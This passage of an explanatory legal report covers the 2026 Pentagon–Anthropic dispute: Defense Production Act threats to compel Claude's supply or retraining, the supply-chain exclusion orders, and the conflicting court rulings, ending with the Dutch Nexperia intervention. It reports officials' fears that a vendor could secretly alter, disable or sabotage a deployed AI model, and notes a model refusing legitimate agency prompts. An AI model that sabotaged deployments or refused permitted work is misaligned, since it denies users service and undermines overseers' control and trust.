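| Nobody expects it | $800 billion | $800 billion | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Investors see an even chance of it | $600 billion | $800 billion | $300 billion | $400 billion |
| The same, while all AI shares fall 10% | $540 billion | $720 billion | $270 billion | $360 billion |
| Investors are certain of it | $400 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |

The last column is closer to the law. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said it would be "manifestly unjust" to let the government lower a property's price by threatening to take it and then pay that lower price. The owners still bear the general fall in AI shares, because the threat did not cause it.

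They would have to prove how much of the fall the threat caused, and when it began. In *Miller*, the court counted from the point when the government was committed to its project. A president's remark to reporters, or a bill with little chance of passing, might not count as a commitment, and a judge could treat an early fall in the price as ordinary political risk. The price would also depend on what investors expected from the courts, and might hardly fall if they were sure of full compensation.

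## The threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act

A government that can order an AI company to supply its model on the government's terms doesn't need shares in the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of such an order on 24 February 2026, when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relies on Heck's description of the meeting, which the government does not dispute.

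In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, but had kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop Pentagon partners and other agencies from working with the company. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

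Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's technology. "The exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains" covers that decision and the lawsuits over it. The government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic under the DPA, so no court has decided whether the law would have allowed it. The answer depends mostly on what the government would have ordered Anthropic to do.

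### What the act lets a president do

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that three of its seven original titles survive. Title III lets the government pay companies or lend them money to expand production. For example, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the Trump administration turned to DPA funding in October 2026 to increase the output of American refineries. Title I contains the powers to compel, and Title VII lets the government demand information.

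- Priority: officials attach a rating to a defence order, and the supplier must fill it before other customers' orders.
- Compelled acceptance: the president can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract and perform it.
- Allocation: the president can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and can attach whatever "conditions" he thinks national defence requires.
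- Information: officials can demand reports and inspect records. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training runs, their safety tests and their model weights.
- Penalties: anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

A $10,000 fine would be too small to matter to Anthropic, though its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply.

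The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), in which he wrote that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. He relied heavily on earlier work by James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court. The government constantly uses the priority power, but Baker found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. He described the allocation power's wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

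### Faster access to the existing model

If other customers were using so much of Anthropic's computing capacity that the Pentagon's requests to Claude were slow, the Pentagon could place a rated order to have its requests handled first. Agencies already use the priority power to buy software and computing services, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. The act also protects a supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays to fill a rated one.

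Anthropic would have a better objection if an order took so much computing power that the public lost access to Claude. A president may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. Anthropic might argue that its service counts as a "material" and that no president had made those findings.

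But Hegseth had not complained about waiting. A priority order would have given him Claude sooner with both restrictions still in the contract.

### The same model without the contract's limits

Hegseth's demand at the meeting was about the contract. The district court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

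This helps the government, which could say it wanted the product Anthropic already supplied, with the same weights and capabilities. Only the terms of sale would change, and the allocation power lets a president set conditions. The government could also order Anthropic to accept a new contract without the restrictions.

Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, gives this argument some support. It lets a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The two restrictions had always been in the policy that covered the Pentagon's use. The regulation also forbids a supplier to impose different terms on a rated order than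 on a comparable ordinary one, which suggests that its drafters expected the government to get the usual terms.

The regulation is weak protection, though, because a company can refuse on those grounds only if the Commerce Department does not direct otherwise, and the president who wants the order also controls that department. Anthropic's terms were also not entirely regular, since it already let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, under a looser policy than its commercial customers had.

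The dispute would then depend on what Congress meant by "conditions". Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation wording arguably favoured the government. The court's later finding that the limits existed only on paper makes the government's case a little stronger. Anthropic's best reply is probably that allocation means dividing a limited supply, as with copper in 1951. Nobody was rationing Claude, and a rule about how a buyer may use a product has little to do with how much each buyer gets.

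### A retrained model

A new contract would not help the government if the model itself refused the work. The government might then order Anthropic to train the refusals out of the model, which looks much more like asking for a new product.

Baker reported that the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He did not think the DPA's text went that far, and wrote that if Congress had meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports the same reading. Judges applying it expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. The doctrine had recently featured in the Supreme Court's ruling against most of Trump's emergency tariffs. It would help Anthropic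 less than it helped the importers if a judge thought that Congress had plainly intended the DPA to let presidents direct private companies.

The government would point out that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of a "critical technology item". It could add that Anthropic already adapts Claude for government customers. The company makes a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. When the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. A judge might therefore see retraining as more of the same work. Anthropic would answer that it had chosen to make those changes, and that it had never sold anyone a model trained to help with autonomous killing.

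The closest precedents come from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the defences against password guessing on the gunman's phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. In a drug case in Brooklyn, a different magistrate judge refused to make Apple help, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Apple could already extract data from that phone, so the ruling did not rest on the difficulty of writing new software.

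The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. The DPA expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic. But a judge could still ask, as the Brooklyn judge did, whether Congress had granted this particular power.

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment. If deciding what a model will refuse is an editorial choice, an order to remove the refusals would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, although several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Apple raised a similar objection to writing code for the FBI in the San Bernardino case, but the case ended before a court ruled on it. The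 argument seems weaker for a model that only the military uses than for a public chatbot, because few people would mistake the military model's answers for Anthropic's opinions.

Winning in court might not get the Pentagon a good model either. The order would bind the company but not its researchers, who could quit, and it would be hard to prove that those who stayed had done less than their best.

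### A copy of the weights

Hegseth did not ask for the weights and had little immediate need for them. The Pentagon was already running Claude on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners, and the district court found that Anthropic had no back door into a model once the government had deployed it in a national security system. A copy of the weights would matter more if Anthropic stopped supplying new models, or if officials wanted to retrain Claude themselves.

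The government would start with the act's definition of "materials", which includes products and the "technical information" that goes with using them. A court that read this definition broadly might treat model weights as a product, or as information needed to use one. The president could then claim the power to allocate the weights. A narrower order might require Anthropic to sell the Pentagon a licence to run Claude on Pentagon machines.

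The act's history helps Anthropic. Congress originally put the power to requisition property in a separate title, which lapsed soon after the steel seizure. If allocation already let a president take a company's property, Congress would hardly have needed that title. On a narrower reading, allocation determines who gets what a company sells, and Anthropic sells the use of Claude but keeps the weights. The Commerce Department's regulation also lets a company turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. But the department could override that as well.

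The power to demand information would probably not get the government a working copy of a model. Biden's order called for companies to report who held their model weights and how they protected them, but not to hand over the weights. Officials may collect information to administer the act or to study what an industry can produce, and running a model in military operations would serve neither purpose.

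The DPA therefore probably does not cover the weights, although no court has considered the question. It applies much more clearly to computing power, because cloud companies already sell it to anyone who can pay. A president could order them to reserve chips for defence work, which would hurt an AI company that rents most of its machines. If a court allowed an order for the weights, Anthropic could still seek compensation for its trade secrets, as "Pesticide data, AI training data and banned products" explains.

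### Whether the threat was enough

Hegseth could succeed without winning any of these arguments in court. As Rozenshtein pointed out, he only needed Anthropic to find the threat credible enough to give in. Baker had made a similar observation about the DPA in general: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". Legal uncertainty helps the government, because a company that defies an order and turns out to be wrong about the law may have committed a crime. Bullock thought Anthropic would most likely respond to a formal order by complying under protest and immediately asking a court to suspend it. Courts can sometimes do that within days, but the steel companies failed to get their mills back that way in 1952.

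A similar threat worked in 1917, when aircraft makers agreed to pool their patents after Congress took up a plan to condemn the patents. Anthropic did not give in, and Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the DPA threat, so their agreement is not evidence that it worked on them.

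Anthropic's refusal is also weak evidence that a DPA threat would fail on its own, because Hegseth threatened exclusion at the same time. Exclusion put Anthropic's business with the Pentagon's partners at risk. A DPA order would have kept the Pentagon as a customer, and Anthropic could have told its staff and the public that it had no choice. Some companies might prefer such an order to signing the same terms voluntarily.

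Making both threats at once also counted against the government in court. In August the district court treated the DPA proposal as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it".

The government defended the designation by saying that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. An official who believed that would have good reason to buy from someone else and very little reason to force Anthropic to retrain a model for military use. Still, a government can want a product and distrust its maker, and the power to compel exists partly for suppliers who will not sell willingly. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers would also have counted against the government if it had later needed to show that Claude was scarce.

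### Where the law stands

Title I is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times. In December 2025 it extended the act to 30 September 2026, and the following summer it used a stopgap spending law to extend it again, to 11 December 2026. The new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the version Congress passed kept the extension. The law took effect when the president signed it on 2 September (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

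Unless Congress acts again, the powers Hegseth threatened to use will lapse after 11 December. They lapsed for ten months from October 1990, which included the whole of the Gulf War, and again briefly in October and November 2025. During the longer lapse, President George H. W. Bush relied on other laws to put military orders first, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which has no expiry date. The DPA's provisions on reviewing foreign takeovers, which the government used to get its golden share in U.S. Steel, are also permanent.

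Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in the House to renew and rewrite the act, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April.

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| General test for Title I orders | The president thinks the order "necessary or appropriate" for national defence | The president thinks it necessary |
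| Controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market | The president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without hardship | The president must also be addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency |
| Time limit on that control | None stated | One year, which the president may extend by up to 180 days |
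| Maximum fine for disobeying an order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Rules on priorities and allocations | Agencies must issue them | Agencies may also waive them to buy critical technologies faster |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the emergency requirement as a condition on any use of Title I. But the requirement appears in the bill's subsection on controlling civilian distribution, which suggests that it applies more narrowly. An order to supply the Pentagon on new terms would not affect Anthropic's other customers, so the president might not need an emergency to issue one. Even if the requirement covers all of Title I, a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, and dozens of past declarations remain in force.

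Deleting "or appropriate" might not change much either. The president would still judge what was necessary, and the Supreme Court refused to question that sort of judgement in *Dakota Central*. The new power to waive regulations would make Anthropic's position worse, because officials could use it to set aside the grounds for refusing an order. The bill also does not settle Baker's question of whether a company must make something it does not already sell.

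The bill would limit government shareholdings more firmly, barring the government from using the act's purchasing powers to acquire shares if that left it with 15% or more of a company. Before any such investment, an official would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. An official would find it hard to say that about Anthropic after its share offering in November.

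In July the House added a renewal of the DPA through 2031 to its annual defence bill and passed the bill 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Davidson had proposed adding his own bill to the defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. If Congress passes another short extension instead, Title I will stay as it was when Hegseth made his threat.

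## The exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains

The government tried to stop federal agencies and military contractors from using Claude. It never compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, and it took no shares, equipment or model weights. Anthropic's lawsuit in California made no claim under the Takings Clause. The company argued that officials had punished it for its opinions and had no legal authority to do so. A district court in California agreed in August 2026. The following month the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a related order that the Pentagon had made under a different law.

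### The contract dispute

For most of 2025, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users already ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not regard those limits as a security risk.

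The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Amodei explained to the Pentagon why Anthropic would not give up its last two limits. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that Congress had not anticipated, so a promise to follow existing law would do little to reassure it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

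The two sides were still politely exchanging draft contract language in private in early March, but they had also been arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on 24 February, and Amodei publicly refused it two days later.

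### Four overlapping orders

President Trump and Hegseth announced the first two orders on social media on 27 February. Hegseth signed the formal papers for the other two on 3 March.

| Order | What it required | Result in court by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out | Judge Rita Lin ruled that agencies could not carry it out |
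| Hegseth's ban on dealings | No contractor, supplier or partner of the military may do any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic may not supply national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

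Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic was the harshest measure. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from buying Claude for its accountants. The government later conceded that no law authorised the ban but never withdrew it.

The other two orders had a basis in statute. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers a wider range of information technology. Challenges to orders under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, both of which it filed on 9 March.

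The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during military operations. He was referring to a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

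### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the first three orders on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

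The government could still have won by proving that it would have issued the same orders if Anthropic had said nothing in public. It argued that the company's refusal of the contract term was reason enough for the orders. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that if officials really believed this, Anthropic could not have avoided the orders by accepting the term.

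Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk and barred it from federal work. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could reach or switch off a model that the Pentagon had deployed. It cannot, and the company could quickly have corrected that mistake. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a new version. Lin answered that there was no emergency, because the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to start using it.

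The statute, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin thought this meant hacking and other covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth had used one from Michael.

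Other agencies' behaviour made the stated fear harder to believe. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using it that month.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It relied on the 1952 steel case, but Lin held that it had not shown a clear limit on what a president may tell agencies to stop using. She did not decide whether the orders took away any property interest, because the damage to Anthropic's reputation and the loss of its right to compete for government work were enough to require a fair process.

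The judge did not order anyone to buy Claude. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and that it could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling therefore gives a company that insists on limits on how its technology is used some protection against government punishment, but none against losing the government as a customer.

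### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, so that order stayed in force even though Lin had blocked the others. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

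At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability might justify the exclusion. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large AI model is a black box, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect.

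Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under the act.

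The main disagreement was about what the act means. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, used dictionary definitions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. He wrote that the question was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

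Henderson thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, if it could enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon found unreasonable. She would have ruled for Anthropic on this ground alone, so she did not consider whether the Pentagon had retaliated.

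The wording partly supports both readings. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice, and a company can extract data without meaning harm. But people do not normally call it manipulation when a supplier states its terms openly and the customer signs them. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Katsas's reading would also cover a great many companies, since software licences routinely forbid some uses. Henderson's reading seems better for that reason, though the text does not rule out Katsas's.

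Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage that Reason published. He accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and excluded the company only when the talks broke down. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like the insults in Hegseth's post is seldom a good basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

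On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice that section 4713 normally requires. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

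### How far the rulings conflict

The courts were interpreting different statutes, so both could be right. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. A judge could decide that Anthropic was not an adversary and still accept Katsas's broad reading of the 2018 act.

Lin and Katsas looked at the same events and drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Where their cases overlap, they cannot both be right. The timing does not settle the question, because in his statement of 26 February Amodei both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the Pentagon. Hegseth had threatened exclusion two days earlier and tied the threat to the term, which supports Katsas's view. But by then the dispute had been in the news for weeks, and in his memo Michael expressly counted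 Anthropic's public statements against the company. A security assessment would not have needed to mention those statements if the contract was the only problem.

Lin also had to explain why the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude and why military contractors could not buy it for unrelated work. A wish to punish the company explains both better than a contract dispute with the Pentagon does. Katsas was reviewing only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the failed negotiations explain much more naturally. It is possible that the Pentagon would have dropped Claude in any case and that officials added the wider bans as punishment.

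The courts also differed over whether the Pentagon had to warn Anthropic first. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to warn a company before applying such a label unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Lin found no such need in Anthropic's case. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude immediately under the 2018 act, which allows officials to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

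If both rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. It may not punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere, and other agencies may not drop Claude simply because Trump told them to. Neither court has to follow the other. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

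### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Hegseth objected partly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. He also accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Michael's complaint was more practical. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, but an officer in the middle of an attack could hardly wait for an answer.

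Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Thayer thought Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable because people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance or when a weapon becomes autonomous, and an officer might hesitate to use Claude in a borderline case. The Pentagon had also seen a supplier's decision affect a war when Elon Musk refused to provide Starlink for a Ukrainian attack. Anthropic had less power than Musk did, though it could sue or withhold the next version of Claude.

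Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But the company held that it knew how its models failed and could decline to supply them for work they could not do safely.

That argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Evidence about reliability can show that a model is not ready to choose targets, and the Pentagon could test that claim itself. The limit on surveillance depends more on a political judgement that the law permits too much. In a democracy Congress should normally make that judgement, but it has not required companies to help with everything the law allows.

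Lin, Thayer and Amodei all accepted that Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms and that the Pentagon could then buy from someone else. They disagreed about whether the government could do more. The government's best reason for going further was that Claude might still reach military systems inside another contractor's software after the Pentagon's own contract ended. Lin pointed out that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary purchasing rules already give officials ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

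CCIA argued that the D.C. Circuit had turned a law against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. A company negotiating a licence used to risk losing one contract. After the ruling, it could also lose its place in other contractors' military products if officials thought its terms unreasonable. Companies will probably accept the Pentagon's terms more readily, or avoid military work altogether and leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

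Fifteen outside groups and individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while only one, Thayer, filed in support of the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers, whose brief makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between the military and the technology industry. Rozenshtein also filed a brief for Anthropic, although he had thought the government had an arguable case for using the DPA.

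### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Most of the evidence of commercial harm comes from Anthropic's statements to Lin's court, though the government offered little to contradict it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the orders. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no role in defence. Anthropic estimated that if all the orders took full effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue in 2026 would be several billion dollars lower.

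Trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" at other companies. Some of their members had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and had to redesign those products to keep their military contracts.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because her March order had blocked most of the restrictions from their fourth week onward, so the company's later growth did not show how the full set would have affected it. Investors evidently accepted the remaining restrictions, since Anthropic's share offering went ahead two months after the D.C. Circuit ruled.

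Anthropic could still lose customers outside the Pentagon because of the remaining exclusion. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The ruling does not require that, but a contractor might find stopping easier than proving that none of its engineers had used Claude on a military project.

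Anthropic asked the courts to cancel the orders but did not seek compensation for lost business, so it will receive none from these cases even if it wins the rehearing and every appeal.

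## Seizure and state control outside the United States

An American owner whose property the government takes can demand just compensation, and Anthropic could challenge its exclusion before independent judges. The rules differ in other countries. A Dutch minister gained a veto over a chipmaker without buying a share, and European judges let Britain nationalise companies at a price that left out three years of growth and inflation. In China, officials can steer a company with a 1% stake or no stake.

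### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its headquarters are in the Netherlands, but Wingtech, a Chinese company, owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines that cut, package and test the chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used the act since 1952 (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Karremans believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a separate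 foreign company that Zhang controlled. Karremans's letter to parliament also described plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites once enough of these had been moved (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

The order let Karremans block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025) explains that for up to a year the company could not relocate parts of its operations or dismiss executives without permission. Ordinary production continued. Karremans told parliament that he was only a supervisor and that reports of a takeover were wrong. The state had something like a golden share, to which Wingtech had never agreed, but it did not take ownership of Nexperia or run its factories.

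The next day, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company disputes division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. In its summary of a later ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denies that this was expropriation. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority while the case lasts. The judges left one share out of the transfer so that Yuching could attend shareholder meetings and see the company's information.

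The government insists that the order and the court case were separate, and legally they were. The judges applied company law and considered conflicts of interest and Zhang's treatment of other managers. But the Dutch state joined the case to explain its order, and the court's measures later allowed Karremans to suspend the order without returning control to Wingtech.

American pressure also played a part. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reports that, according to court papers, US officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country. Both accounts can be true, because he could have decided to act on his own if he expected American restrictions to cripple the company.

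### How China responded

On 4 October 2025 China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. China began letting shipments through after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. He still required Nexperia to tell him when it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

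Wingtech still did not get the company back. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. By then the Chinese plants had split from the rest of the group. Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal* reports that in June an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court recommended rejecting Wingtech's and Zhang's appeals against the original measures. The advice does not bind the court.

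Each side has also sued the other. A court in Dongguan, China, froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million (Evertiq, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million*, 2026). Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, roughly €1 billion, in that case. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

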